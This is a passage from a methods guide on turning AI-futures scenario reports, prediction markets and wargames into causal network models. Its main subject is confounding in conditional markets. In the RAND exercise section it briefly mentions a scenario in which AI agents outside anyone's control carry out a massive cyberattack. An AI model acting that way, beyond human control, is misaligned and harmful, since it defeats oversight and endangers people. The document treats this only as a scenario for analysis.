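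In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) used language models to extract factors and causal links from a newspaper essay on ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and colleagues. They instructed the models to list the nouns, keep those that could rise or fall, and then look for verbs that connected them. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 factors and GPT-4.1 found 20. The combined map has 24, so only 11 appear in both models' lists.

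Panda and colleagues averaged the maps and counted a missing link as zero, so a link that only one model found loses half its strength, even if the other model overlooked it. It would be safer to keep every link that either model finds and check each against the text. When they ran the Gemini map forward, it predicted that the use of generative AI would come in waves, which the essay never mentions. They consider the waves implicit in the essay's causal claims. But the waves may instead come from updating all the map's factors at once, which was enough by itself to create an endless cycle in the earlier balance example.

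For a long report, a builder could have two language models extract links separately, with a quotation for each link, and have a person check the results. The person should spend most of their time looking for links that both models missed.

### How CFG went from 25 parameters to five scenarios

Reports are more useful when they explain how their writers chose the drivers. CFG describes its process, which ran from August 2024 to April 2025, in unusual detail. Its staff started with 25 parameters, choosing factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. They then cut the list to nine core parameters that were as causally independent of one another as possible:

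- AI agents reliable enough for ordinary office tasks
- automated AI research
- guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse
- alignment methods that still work when AI is too advanced for people to check
- a US lead over China of less than a year
- one developer at least a year ahead of all others
- powerful open-weight models
- escalating strategic rivalry between the United States and China
- a multilateral AI safety agreement

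The published tables list another 13 parameters, all of which CFG rejected. It rejected ten as "upstream", meaning they matter mainly through their effect on something else, and three as "downstream", meaning they mostly follow from other parameters. Three of the original 25 parameters remain unaccounted for.

Treating each core parameter as yes/no gives 512 combinations. CFG looked at pairs and triplets of parameters and left out combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little relevance to policy. A model builder can learn very different things from the four exclusions CFG describes.

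| What CFG left out | CFG's reason | What a builder can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating rivalry without automated research | AI would probably not become a national security priority without rapid gains from automated research | A link from automated research to rivalry |
| One developer a year ahead of everyone and a US lead over China of under a year, with no treaty | Both cannot be true at once | Mostly a matter of definition |
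| Separate treatment of alignment where research is not automated | Less capable AI makes alignment less critical | A condition on how much alignment matters |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse scenarios are more relevant to policy | Nothing about how likely misuse is |

The exclusion about leads rules out more than the definitions require. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, the US lead would be under a year, and the two facts would be compatible without a treaty. CFG doesn't discuss this case.

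The four exclusions leave 210 combinations (5 × 7 × 3 × 2). That counts 5 of the 8 combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry, 7 of the 8 for the two leads and the treaty, 3 of the 4 for open weights and guardrails, and both states of the agents parameter. CFG then grouped these into ten narratives. It started with a typical story, such as automated research with a narrow US lead and no treaty, and asked whether changing another parameter would matter to a policymaker. If not, the variation did not get its own scenario. Most of the narrowing therefore came from judgements about what readers need, and the combinations dropped at this stage may still be possible.

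CFG drafted the stories year by year and revised them after feedback from 20 experts, none with direct ties to industry. The five finished scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

CFG had assumed that escalating AI rivalry, especially with state-backed projects, would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long period of division without fighting, so Arms Race now has two endings, "Hot War" and "Multipolar World". A model builder should therefore give the link from rivalry to war a probability between 0 and 1, although CFG gives no figure. The builder should also look for a driver that determines which ending occurs, such as whether the two governments can still talk to each other in a crisis.

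CFG publishes some numbers, but they are not evidence for causal links. For example, the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Take-off. CFG chose these rates to match the stories, so a model builder who used them to show that more computing power brings faster progress would only be repeating CFG's assumption.

### Are the nine parameters independent?

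CFG tried to make its nine core parameters as independent as possible, but the combinations it excluded as inconsistent show that they depend on one another. If they were fully independent, every combination would be possible. For example, ruling out an arms race without automated research only makes sense if one affects the other.

CFG's reasons for choosing the parameters also contain causal links. A large US lead could reduce the pressure towards an arms race. A clear front-runner would have more time to work on alignment. Misuse could change the chances of both an arms race and a treaty, and an arms race could lead developers to neglect safety.

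CFG's list of rejected parameters is one of the best places in the study to look for causal links. Independence is a reasonable aim for a small set of stories, since two drivers that always move together add little variety. But a network model needs drivers that affect each other, so CFG's reasons for rejecting a parameter are often reasons for including it. For example, CFG calls public backlash "upstream" because backlash makes a treaty more likely. "Decentralised mayhem" adds that cyberattacks cause public outrage, and together the two claims suggest a chain from incidents to backlash to a treaty. CFG also says that poor security at AI companies could let model weights leak or help China catch up.

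Ruling out futures that have an arms race but no automated research still needs care. In the five-factor example, the arrow runs the other way, from rivalry to automated research. With the earlier figures, rivalry escalates in 30 percent of futures and research is not automated in a fifth of those, so the combination occurs in 6 percent of all futures. CFG's method sets that probability to zero, but its stated reason is only that AI would "likely" not become a national security priority, so a builder should enter a low probability instead. Governments could also start racing because they *expect* automated research, and then continue even if it never arrives.

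### The UK's AI 2030 scenarios

GO-Science also built its scenarios from combinations of drivers, but it shortened its list by merging drivers, whereas CFG mostly discarded them. Desk research and expert workshops produced 27 "sub-uncertainties", which the team grouped into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI is, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed implausible combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for five that were diverse and interesting. More than 70 experts contributed overall, though they had to work quickly because the scenarios were for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

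Merging items keeps more topics in view but can hide the links between them. At the high-use extreme, AI is part of many daily routines and public sentiment is positive, so a future in which businesses use AI heavily and the public resents it fits neither extreme. One of the final scenarios, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", is close to that future and is rated 3 out of 5 for use. A builder should therefore go back to the 27 original items, where business use and public sentiment are separate. The evidence chapter is more useful for finding links, because it describes how each uncertainty relates to the others.

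That chapter also lists changes that GO-Science considered more certain, such as frontier models continuing to improve for a few years and a few companies staying at or near the frontier. All five scenarios assume these changes. A builder should copy them too and record their date, because a driver that looked settled in January 2024 may have become uncertain since.

### What the reports leave out

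GO-Science wanted to give policymakers problems to solve, so it left out largely benign futures. It also left out any new UK government policy, so that readers could test their own ideas. It says that a better future is possible, but someone who counts its scenarios could still get the impression that AI nearly always goes badly, or that regulation has no effect on safety.

Leaving out good outcomes can even make unrelated variables look linked. Suppose there are four equally likely futures, one for each combination of high or low international cooperation and safe or unsafe AI. Neither variable affects the other. A team removes the future with high cooperation and safe AI because it is too benign. In the remaining three, AI is always unsafe when cooperation is high, but only half the time when cooperation is low. Anyone who treated these futures as data would conclude that cooperation makes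 AI less safe.

The same risk exists with the real scenarios, which GO-Science scored from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Across the five scenarios, cooperation never rises above 3, and its correlation with capability is −0.79. Experts chose these scenarios by vote from a list that excluded easy futures, so the correlation reflects their choices and isn't evidence that more capable AI drives countries apart. Anyone modelling a treaty will find little in the scenarios about what happens once countries cooperate closely.

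CFG selected combinations for relevance too. It says it left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, even though that combination is not unlikely. As a result, powerful open weights always come with inadequate guardrails in the combinations it kept. If a builder turned that pattern into a link, the link would have the maximum possible strength because of CFG's selection, not because of anything about AI.

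A driver or link in a report is a candidate for the model, but the report may leave out important ones. Before excluding something because a report omits it, the builder should find out whether the writers thought it impossible, thought it unlikely or had no use for it. If the report gives no reason, the builder can ask experts about the missing driver or link.

### Shared sources and reviewers

Reports on AI futures also draw on one another. CFG used *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, as a guide to how fast computing power could grow. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of that project were among CFG's 20 reviewers, and CFG had already taken ideas about drivers from a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. When CFG and *AI 2027* agree on a link, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

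A few influential models also connect reports that look separate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names two that are shaping expectations in research, industry and government: Cotra's "Biological Anchors" and Tom Davidson's framework for AI takeoff. Davidson was also one of CFG's reviewers. Both CFG and GO-Science use data from the research group Epoch AI. CFG had already chosen its method when GO-Science's scenarios came out, but it says they further supported that choice.

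Language models add a newer kind of overlap when one helps to draft a report and a similar one extracts links from it. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* from the lead researcher's outlines, and people then checked and revised the drafts. A similar model used to extract links from such a text may readily accept claims that it would have generated itself. A builder should therefore trace each important link back to the earliest argument for it, and record who reviewed the report and which models helped to write it.

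## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms publish probabilities and update them as news comes in, whereas scenario writers mostly avoid giving them. A model builder can often use these probabilities to estimate the state of a driver. They are much weaker evidence for causal links, even when a question has the form "If X happens, will Y happen?"

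### Prices and pooled forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a binding agreement on AI (T) enters into force by 2035. A price of 16 cents implies a probability of about 16 percent, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. In October 2004, a $1 contract on John Kerry winning the US presidential election cost 39 cents on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that Hahn and Tetlock (2006) describe in *Information Markets*. Other markets, such as Manifold, use play money.

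On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, which has no prices, each forecaster enters a probability. The site pools these into one community forecast and scores forecasters once the answer is known. In a market, people who stake more move the price further, whereas a platform's organisers decide how much weight each forecaster gets. Who takes part seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that elite crowds' advantage over ordinary ones is substantially larger than the gap between markets and pooled forecasts.

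For the five-factor example, forecasts on five well-worded questions would give the overall probabilities of rivalry, automated research, an incident, an agreement and large-scale harm. Only the probability of rivalry (R) goes directly into the network, because no arrows point to R. The network calculates the other four from its links, so the forecasts for those serve as checks. If the builder's tables imply a 40 percent chance of an agreement and the market price is 16 cents, at least one of the figures is wrong, or they are based on different definitions of an agreement.

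### How a conditional market works

To get at a link, an exchange can offer a bet with a refund. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, explains the rules with a climate treaty, and they work the same way for an AI agreement. A contract on harm (H), conditional on an agreement (T), has three possible results:

- If the agreement enters into force and large-scale harm follows, the contract pays $1.
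- If the agreement enters into force and no such harm follows, it pays nothing.
- If there is no agreement by the deadline, the buyer gets the purchase price back.

Because the market refunds everyone if there is no agreement, a buyer only has to think about futures with one, and the price should settle near P(H | T). A second market, which refunds everyone if there is an agreement, gives P(H | not T).

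Robin Hanson, an economist who has worked on these markets since the 1990s, describes an equivalent method in his slides *Conditional Markets*. Traders buy one asset that pays $1 if both events happen and another that pays $1 if the condition is met. Dividing the first price by the second gives the conditional probability. If "agreement and harm" costs 1.24 cents and "agreement" costs 16 cents, the probability of harm given agreement, P(H | T), is 7.75 percent.

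If a site lists only one of the two conditional questions, a builder can calculate the other:

P(Y | not X) = [P(Y) − P(X) × P(Y | X)] / [1 − P(X)]

Dynomight used a play-money market to compare the chance that anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 with and without a NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders put the chance at 6 percent overall and 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone, which they thought 5 percent likely. The chance without a no-fly zone was therefore (6 − 0.05 × 18) / 0.95, or 5.4 percent.

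Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs. Forecasters enter a probability for each case, and only the case that occurs can count towards their score. Markets with refunds select cases in the same way, so the following argument applies to both.

### Why a conditional price is not a causal link

A no-fly zone might start a nuclear war, but declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks, and they might then do other dangerous things. Dynomight's general argument has five steps:

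1. A conditional bet counts only in futures where its condition comes true, so at best its price equals P(H | T).
2. Those futures may differ from the rest in more ways than the agreement itself.
3. Someone deciding whether to bring about an agreement needs P(H | do T).
4. The two probabilities are sure to match only if harm does not lead to the agreement and no confounder affects both.
5. Refunding the other bets does nothing to bring this about.

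The first step assumes perfect prices, so better-informed traders would not solve the problem. A contract that counts only harm occurring after the agreement solves part of it, because that harm cannot have caused the agreement. However, a confounder could still have caused both.

Suppose a serious incident (W) has a probability of 0.2 and makes governments much more willing to sign. Rivalry is held fixed to keep the example simple, so the incident is the only variable to adjust for.

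| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of an agreement | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of harm without an agreement | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of harm with an agreement | 10% | 1% |

The agreement halves the risk in both columns. It doesn't matter here whether incidents cause harm or are only a sign of automated research, as in the five-factor model.

The overall chance of an agreement is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. An incident has happened in 0.12 / 0.16 = 75 percent of the futures with an agreement, but in only 0.08 / 0.84 = 9.5 percent of those without one. The two conditional markets should therefore settle at:

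P(H | T) = 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 1% = 7.8%

P(H | not T) = 0.095 × 20% + 0.905 × 2% = 3.7%

Imposing or blocking an agreement leaves the chance of an incident at 20 percent:

P(H | do T) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

P(H | do not T) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

A builder who read the prices as a causal link would conclude that the agreement roughly doubles the risk, when it actually halves it.

Traders who know that the agreement works cannot profit by correcting the price. If a trader sold 100 contracts at 2.8 cents and the agreement came into force, they would collect $2.80 and owe $7.75 on average.

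The same difficulty has arisen in real markets. In January 2004, prices on the Iowa exchange implied that John Edwards would win 55 percent of the two-party presidential vote if the Democrats nominated him, compared with 50 percent if they nominated Kerry. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's book, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz point out that Edwards had only a 15 percent chance of the nomination. To win it, he would have needed a very good campaign or a shift in public mood, and either would also have helped him in November. If the party had picked him because of the price, he might not have had those advantages.

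### Recovering the causal effect

One remedy is to condition on the confounder as well. In the example, four markets would give the chance of harm for each combination of incident and agreement, the four percentages at the bottom of the table. Averaging these with a weight of 20 percent for an incident and 80 percent for no incident gives the correct 2.8 and 5.6 percent.

This works only if the builder has listed every confounder, and the number of markets doubles with each yes/no confounder, so five would require 64 markets. The blogger Anders, who made the case against conditional prices in 2015, adds that almost all of these markets would end in refunds, so traders have little reason to trade in them. In the example, the market on harm after an agreement without an incident has a 4 percent chance of paying anyone. Dynomight also dislikes the remedy because a builder can easily control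 by mistake for something that the agreement itself changes.

Another remedy is to randomise the decision. A decision-maker could announce that they will roll a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, they refund all bets and decide however they like, using the prices if they wish. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss settles the matter. Since nothing else influences the coin toss, the price is an estimate of the causal effect. The drawback is that the decision-maker must occasionally follow the coin toss, and no government would do that with a treaty. Randomising is more realistic for small links inside a model. For example, people could bet on the results of proposed trials of how much AI tools speed up researchers, and a funder could run a few of the trials, chosen at random.

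Hanson offers a less risky version in *Decision Selection Bias*. An organisation would randomly reject about 5 percent of the proposals it was going to accept, rather than adopt bad ones. He says this corrects only the estimate for not adopting a proposal. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random. They probably would, because ordinary rejections would otherwise still affect the price.

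Sometimes an unexpected event moves a prediction market in a way that resembles a randomised experiment. In 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election rose and fell with the US stock market, partly because bad economic news hurt both. A simple regression that ignored this implied that his winning would raise share prices by about 20 percent. Election night gave a cleaner test. Misleading exit polls cut Bush's chances by about 25 percentage points and share prices by 1 percent, which implies an effect of about 4 percent. When the real results came in, his chances rose by more than 60 points and share prices by about 1.5 percent, which implies an effect of 2.5 percent.

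The builder could use the same approach to measure the link from T to H with two ordinary markets and no refunds. The builder would need news that changed the chance of an agreement and could not affect harm in any other way, such as a senator falling ill before a close ratification vote. Both markets would also need enough trading for their prices to react within hours.

### Letting the market decide

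Hanson's preferred answer is to tie the decision to the prices. In futarchy, the form of government he proposed, people vote on goals and use market prices to choose policies. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision-makers use information that the prices don't reflect. He therefore recommends that market prices determine the decision directly or that the decision-makers trade in the market. In either case, everyone should know exactly when the decision will be made.

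In the worked example, the prices mislead because governments would learn about an incident after today's traders had placed their bets, and would then act on it. If today's prices alone settled whether there would be an agreement, signing could not depend on a later incident, so the prices would no longer mislead. They would be 2.8 and 5.6 cents, and the agreement would go ahead.

Dynomight replied in 2025 with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it's heads. Each coin has a market whose contracts pay $1 for heads. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and holders of the other coin's contracts get their money back. A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If B turns out to be the tails coin, other traders will find out, its price will collapse, and the buyer will get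 a refund.

Manifold user Bolton Bailey set up this market and added an announcement of B's true nature a day before trading closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B rose to about 90 percent, far above its 59 percent chance of landing heads.

In the comments on Dynomight's essay, So8res argued that such a bias cannot change which option wins, because a trader who pushes an option's price into first place makes the bets on that option count. That trader can no longer rely on a refund, so they should not pay more than they think the option is worth. Dynomight replied that traders hold different information. An option's win suggests that other traders know something good about it, so people will not simply bid what they currently believe.

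In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that both Bailey's market and a second version by Dynomight produce badly biased prices. In the second version, a random number can, on any day, either end the market or reveal coin B's nature. The two are equally likely, so half the time the market ends before anyone learns about B. If B has the higher price until then, its contract counts in 79.5 percent of cases, 50 percent because the market ends early and 29.5 percent because B proves to be the heads coin. The contract pays out in 59 percent of all cases, so its fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or 74 cents.

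At 74 cents B beats A, so an early end would mean that the slightly worse coin is flipped. The error can be larger. If B had only a 45 percent chance of being the heads coin, its fair price would be 62 cents (0.45 / 0.725), and it would still beat a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. So8res's argument fails here because a trader who pushes B into first place may still get a refund if bad news arrives before the decision.

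Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that prices go wrong when information can arrive between the bet and the decision. Hanson thinks organisations can avoid this. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a new market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option. Dynomight thinks the problem usually arises, and points out that no payout rule can fix it. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in refunded cases expect the same profit from any contract, so they will pay the same price, and that price cannot reflect their disagreement.

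Experiments have not settled how often this matters. The Manifold newsletter calls the coin market artificial and mentions another test, in which users let a decision market choose their rock-paper-scissors moves against one opponent. They won four rounds to three, hardly better than guessing.

Dynomight's warning applies fully to scenario models, because any decision on an AI agreement is probably years away and governments will make it knowing much more than today's traders. The forecasting company FutureSearch says a conditional forecast can stand in for a causal one if a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. An AI agreement fits these conditions much less well than a chief executive's choice of supplier next week, because it would involve many governments, have no fixed date and probably include a right to withdraw.

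### Trading on a whole network

Separate conditional markets soon become unmanageable because, as Hanson notes, there are so many possible pairs of events that each conditional question attracts few traders. In a combinatorial market, everyone instead trades on one shared set of probabilities. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Sun, Hanson and colleagues, describes a market in which traders edit probabilities stored as a Bayesian network.

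An automatic market maker is a program that takes the other side of any trade at a calculated price, so nobody has to wait for a partner. Under the payment rule in *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015), a trader who moves an event's probability from p to x receives b × log(x/p) points if the event happens and b × log[(1 − x)/(1 − p)] if it does not, where b sets the size of the stakes.

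Suppose b is 100, the logarithm is natural, and the network's probability of an agreement after an incident is 50 percent. A trader raises it to 60 percent.

| What happens | Trader's points |
|---|---|
| Incident and agreement | +18.2 |
| Incident, no agreement | −22.3 |
| No incident | 0 |

If the trader's 60 percent is right, they gain an average of about 2 points (0.6 × 18.2 − 0.4 × 22.3) when there is an incident. If the original 50 percent was right, they lose an average of about 2 points.

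The edits also affect the rest of the network. With the earlier figures, raising the chance of an incident from 20 to 30 percent automatically raises the chance of an agreement from 16 to 21.5 percent. In separate markets, someone would have to notice the connection and trade on it.

The software also avoids setting aside more points than a trader could lose. If the same trader lowers the chance of an agreement if there is no incident from 50 to 40 percent, that trade again risks 22.3 points. The two trades cannot both lose, because an incident either happens or doesn't, so the software sets aside 22.3 points rather than 44.6.

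Hanson, Laskey and others built two such markets at George Mason University with money from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. DAGGRE covered world events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month, as Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) report in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and had more than 10,000 users. It had about 800 questions and some 200 forecasts a day, counting both direct and conditional edits, so each question received an average of one forecast every four days. Small payments for activity produced large bursts of forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

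George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) claims that the method did 40 percent better than a simple average of forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions. The university is describing its own project, and a simple average is an easy standard to beat. The figure also doesn't show that the links helped, because traders who do well gain points and influence in any market, and that alone could explain the improvement. SciCast later lost its main funding and was on hiatus by January 2016, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast*.

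For the 2012 US elections, Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues let people bet on any of millions of combinations of presidential, Senate and governors' races, which produced conditional estimates (*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*). Elections suit the method well because every contract has a clear result on a known date.

A combinatorial market rewards traders only for good conditional probabilities, so its arrows need not represent causes. It can still help with confounding. If the market covers incidents, agreements and harm, the builder can get all four percentages in the earlier table from it, without opening four markets, and use them to calculate P(H | do T). A commenter on Anders's post similarly suggests that betting can supply the probabilities while a causal graph determines what to calculate. The graph has to come from another source, such as an expert panel,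 and the result is wrong if the graph leaves out a confounder.

### Long waits, thin trading and vague questions

A trader whose money is tied up for years loses the interest it could have earned. The Manifold newsletter gives the example of a conditional market on war with Venezuela by 2030, priced at 50 percent when it should be at 80, with a 50 percent chance that the condition fails and traders get a refund. The newsletter overstates the problem when it says that nobody who can earn 4 percent in a savings account would correct the price, since the expected profit is 30 percent and four years' interest comes to about 17. But the problem becomes severe when the condition is unlikely and the deadline is distant.

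If the contract on harm given an agreement, which is worth 7.75 cents, runs for ten years, there is an 84 percent chance that the exchange returns the stake without interest, while $1 in savings grows to $1.48. Buying the contract beats saving only if its price is below about 2 cents, and betting against harm beats saving only if the price is above about 77 cents. At prices in between, a trader who knows the right price has no financial reason to correct a wrong one. An exchange could reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes. Sites that use points avoid the lost interest, but their users still have little reason to work hard on a question that will probably never be scored.

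Market prices also understate the probability of catastrophes, because money may be worth less after large-scale harm, or the exchange may no longer exist to pay out. If traders value a dollar in that future at half a dollar today, a true probability of 10 percent produces a price of about 5 cents.

Thin trading also makes a price easier to manipulate. In October 2004 someone pushed Bush's re-election contract from 53 to 10, and other traders reversed the fall within a day. A market with five regular traders may not recover so quickly. The Manifold newsletter describes manipulation as a real problem and cites a study on the site itself.

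Even busy markets depend on how their contracts are worded. One exchange offered a contract on whether Yasser Arafat would leave the Palestinian state by the end of 2005. When he fell ill in late 2004, traders asked whether flying to Paris for treatment counted as leaving, and whether dying did. The exchange decided that only dying counted. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also warn about contracts on reported figures. A market on Baghdad's crime rate would track reported crime, which may fall when conditions get so bad that people stop reporting it. A question about serious AI incidents has the same weakness, because developers can keep incidents quiet. The builder should read the resolution rules and treat the question as an indicator if it measures only what becomes public.

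### Conditional questions about AI

The most popular questions may not be the ones a scenario model needs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that trading fell quickly as topics became more specialised. Markets on sport and elections did well, but the few on topics such as Palestinian statehood had little success. A driver may therefore be missing from every platform only because few people enjoy betting on it.

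For AI risk, Metaculus has a series based on the conditional trees study by McCaslin and colleagues. The series opened in August 2024 and runs until July 2100. Its ten questions include the study's main question (on human extinction by 2100), four of the study's most informative nearer-term indicators, and four conditional pairs, each linking one indicator to extinction.

The pairs give a builder four candidate links, all to extinction, and none between nearer-term drivers such as an incident and an agreement. Forecasters also have very little incentive to be accurate on the extinction question, since most of them will not live to see it resolved and few people would be left to score a "yes". The forecasts are best treated as a survey of people interested in AI risk. Before using them, a builder should check how many people answered each half of a pair and when they last updated, because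 a figure based on a few old entries may look as precise as one based on hundreds of recent ones.

Builders can also create markets for the questions they need on Manifold, as Bailey did with the coins. For the link from incidents to agreements, three questions would be enough to start with: whether a defined incident will happen by the end of 2027, whether governments will open formal treaty talks by the end of 2028 if it does, and whether they will if it does not. With such short deadlines, forecasters soon learn how they did, and a small subsidy can attract people to a topic they would otherwise ignore. The answers would still be conditional probabilities, so the builder should ask separately about anything, such as easing rivalry, that could make both an incident less likely and talks more likely.

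## Workshops, games and other joint scenario exercises

In a joint exercise, participants respond to one another, so a model builder can watch a feedback loop form. For example, they can work through what China would do if the United States proposed an AI treaty, and how American companies would respond to China's answer. A prediction market price for the treaty doesn't show these responses. Surveys don't help much either. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) points out that they record what people think but not why. Interviews can collect reasons, but an expert interviewed alone has to imagine every side's reply.

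Participants can work together to draw a causal diagram (group model building), play companies and governments in a role-play game, or write a scenario. Joint writing provides the least information about how the sides react to each other, because the same team decides what every side does, as CFG's staff did. A model builder can treat causal links from joint writing like those from any other published scenario.

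### Drawing a causal diagram together

Group model building grew out of system dynamics. A facilitator usually starts by asking which factor worries the participants and how it has changed over time. Participants list possible causes on their own, pool their lists and propose arrows from cause to effect, which the facilitator draws on a shared screen. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two factors move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. The group then looks for feedback loops, and a modeller may turn the diagram into a simulation.

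A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces any change, and one with an odd number counteracts it. Suppose a group adds an arrow to the five-factor example to show that a treaty (T) lowers rivalry (R). Rivalry already makes a treaty less likely, so this loop has two minus signs and rivalry reinforces itself. The new arrow also completes a longer loop, in which rivalry speeds up automated research (A), automated research causes incidents (W), incidents lead to a treaty, and the treaty lowers rivalry. That loop has one minus sign, so it limits rivalry. Which loop has the stronger effect depends on their strengths and delays, which the group has to estimate separately.

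There is considerable evidence that these workshops change participants' beliefs, but less that they make those beliefs more accurate. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom (2002) reviewed 107 cases in *Group Model Building Effectiveness*, and in most of them, participants reportedly understood the problem better or agreed more. But few of the cases had a comparison group, and people who have spent days on a diagram are likely to say they learned something. The graph-sharing experiment by Bolger and colleagues, described earlier, is a better test of accuracy and found an improvement, but its participants did not argue face to face.

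A model builder can at least measure how a workshop changes participants' views by having each of them draw the main causal links alone before the workshop and again afterwards. If most of the second drawings have moved towards the most senior person's first drawing, deference is a more likely explanation than learning.

### Intelligence Rising

Avin's survey of methods led to Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 test events with 3 to 70 participants. The game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Some represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and others represent developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. Facilitators run the game, and the teams make choices turn by turn as it moves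 towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Axios reports several of the patterns they found, and each bears on the five-factor example:

- A race usually develops between the technology companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. This supports a link from competition to incidents. It also makes companies' public statements a poor indicator of how careful they are.
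- Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The five-factor example has no arrow from rivalry to large-scale harm (H), and this is a reason to add one.
- Misinformation, bias and other problems appear well before very powerful AI does, so W needs a substantial probability even when research is not automated.

The game's developers also say they have grown more concerned about military action. That could reflect a real change in how people expect governments to behave, but the players may just have read more alarming news before the later games.

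Words such as "usually", "often" and "sometimes" are enough to establish the direction of a causal link but not its strength. The findings also depend on what facilitators noticed and remembered, and people remember a missile strike more easily than a turn in which nobody escalated.

### The games behind AI 2027 and a RAND crisis exercise

The AI Futures Project developed *AI 2027* with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Games are useful to scenario writers because players try moves that the writers would not have thought of. But the finished scenario, which the project presents as a best guess, tells one story with two alternative endings, so readers can't tell whether players took a given step in 20 games or only one. A model builder who wants to know how often a step occurs could record new games, since the project offers to run its exercise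 for other groups or let them run it themselves.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter exercise that the RAND Corporation ran four times with different participants. Each session takes two hours, with 10 to 16 people playing senior US officials who advise the president. In the first turn, they face a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Note-takers record the discussion, and the researchers compare the notes across sessions.

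Participants favoured very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. The five-factor example has an arrow from incidents to a treaty, but no driver for who gets the blame. With the earlier figures, a treaty has a 5 percent chance if rivalry escalates and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. If blaming China made escalation 60 percentage points more likely, that alone would cut the chance of a treaty by 15 points (0.6 × 25). An incident could then make a treaty less likely overall, even though it makes the danger obvious.

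Everyone in the RAND exercise plays an American official, and the researchers wrote the second turn in advance, so no Chinese team can respond to the American move. The exercise is therefore evidence about how one government might react. Evidence about a feedback loop between two governments would have to come from a game in which people play both sides.

### Turning a session into links

To use a game in a model, the builder needs a log of every move, why the player made it, and what they knew at the time. Players should write down their reasons before the other teams respond, because afterwards they may give reasons that fit the outcome.

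The link from automated research to rivalry is a good case to work through. The original five-factor graph has only the reverse link, from R to A, but CFG's reasons for excluding some combinations imply a link from A to R as well. Here is part of an invented log:

| Turn | Move | Player's reason | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A US company reveals that AI now does most of its research | To attract investors | A changes to "yes" |
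| 3 | China triples funding for its own developers | It fears that the US lead will become permanent | A raises R |
| 3 | The United States bans more chip exports | The president promised this before the game began | Campaign promise raises R |
| 4 | China offers talks | It has decided that it cannot catch up | A lowers R |

Without the reasons, a coder would probably have counted the export ban as a response to automated research. The two Chinese moves point in opposite directions, which suggests that automated research may raise rivalry while the other side thinks it can catch up, and lower it once it doesn't. The builder could add the size of the lead as a driver and look for the same reversal in other sessions. The log also shows a delay of one turn, but converting that into months is only as reliable as the game's timetable.

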